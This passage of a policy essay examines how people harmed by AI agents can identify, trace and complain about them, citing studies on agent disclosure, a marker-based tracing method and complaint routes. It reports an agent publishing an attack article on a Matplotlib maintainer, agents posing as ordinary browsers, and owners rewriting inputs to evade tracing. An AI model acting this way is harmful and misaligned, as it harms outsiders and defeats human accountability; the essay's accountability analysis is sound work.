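Making companies publish their weights would be cheaper, but it wouldn't by itself make cyclists any safer. It might even attract customers to the most selfish company. Publication would mainly help auditors, insurers and courts, who could compare the published weights with the ones they measure.

### What an injured outsider needs

An injured cyclist can't run 2,000 simulations to check whether payment affects whom an agent harms. Before an auditor can help her, she needs to know that an agent was involved, find out who is responsible for it, and have standing, which is the legal right to complain.

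A robotaxi usually has a company's name on the side, so a cyclist it injures can at least find the operator. Someone harmed online may not know that a machine did it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented policy of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Only seven published the stable names and network addresses that let a website recognise them, and six presented themselves as ordinary browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests in a way that websites could verify.

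Companies have a reason not to identify their agents. Chen and colleagues found that about one site in five refused a visitor that gave an AI agent's name but would have admitted the same visitor as a browser. A genuine agent that sites could verify by its address got 77% of the pages that had refused an imitation using the same name. So if website owners want agents to identify themselves, they probably need to stop refusing the ones that do, and verification seems to make that easier.

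In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Shambaugh knew it was an agent but not who was running it, and wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that there was "zero traceability". The operator came forward days later but stayed anonymous, and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Payment doesn't seem to have played any part, but someone harmed for a paying customer's benefit would have had the same difficulty finding out who was running the agent.

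*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to trace an agent. An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference number in a reply. The investigator notes the time and asks AI companies to search their records for the marker. If a company finds it, the record shows which account was running the agent. In the researchers' tests, this worked every time the marker reached the model unchanged.

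An owner who wants to hide can have software rewrite everything before the model sees it. To handle this, the researchers used combinations of ordinary features, such as a message's tone and topic, which are harder to remove. With five features in a conversation, they traced 96% of the marked conversations but also wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. If 1,000 other conversations were going on at the same time, about 15 innocent accounts would also match, so a match is a reason to investigate but isn't proof. Owners who knew the possible features and rewrote them cut the success rate to 19%.

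The method also requires the AI company's cooperation, and it doesn't work on models that people run on their own computers. An agent that has already caused harm and moved to another task may never read the marker. In Shambaugh's case, the operator switched between several AI models, so an investigator might have had to ask several companies, each holding only part of the record.

An outsider who has found the owner still needs somewhere to take her complaint. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, including 46 research papers, for clear descriptions of how an agent acts and what happens when it goes wrong.

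| What the document clearly describes | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools the agent uses | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A pause for checking before an important action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the damage | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge an action and get a review | 1 |

Only one document had a clear route for complaints, and it covered AI design in general rather than a working agent. Nearly half the documents mentioned that agents affect third parties, so their authors hadn't simply overlooked outsiders.

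These figures don't show how many companies lack a complaints process. One researcher did the main classification, and many of the papers were about other subjects. A company may also handle complaints without describing the process publicly, though outsiders can't use a process they don't know about.

Shi and DiFranzo give the example of an agent that changes an airline booking for several travellers. The customer who gave the instructions can see what the agent did, but another traveller may learn only that her seat is gone. They suggest giving everyone affected a reference number for the action, the name of the organisation responsible and a way to get the action corrected, without showing them the customer's private messages.

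An injured cyclist should have the same rights, plus the right to a test that suits her case better. If she suspects that the taxi put its passenger first, a regulator could make the company replay the crash in a simulator, once with the passenger's plan changed and once with her risk and the passenger's swapped. One replay might not settle the matter, but a changed result would justify testing the whole fleet. She shouldn't have to prove beforehand that payment mattered, because the company holds nearly all the evidence.
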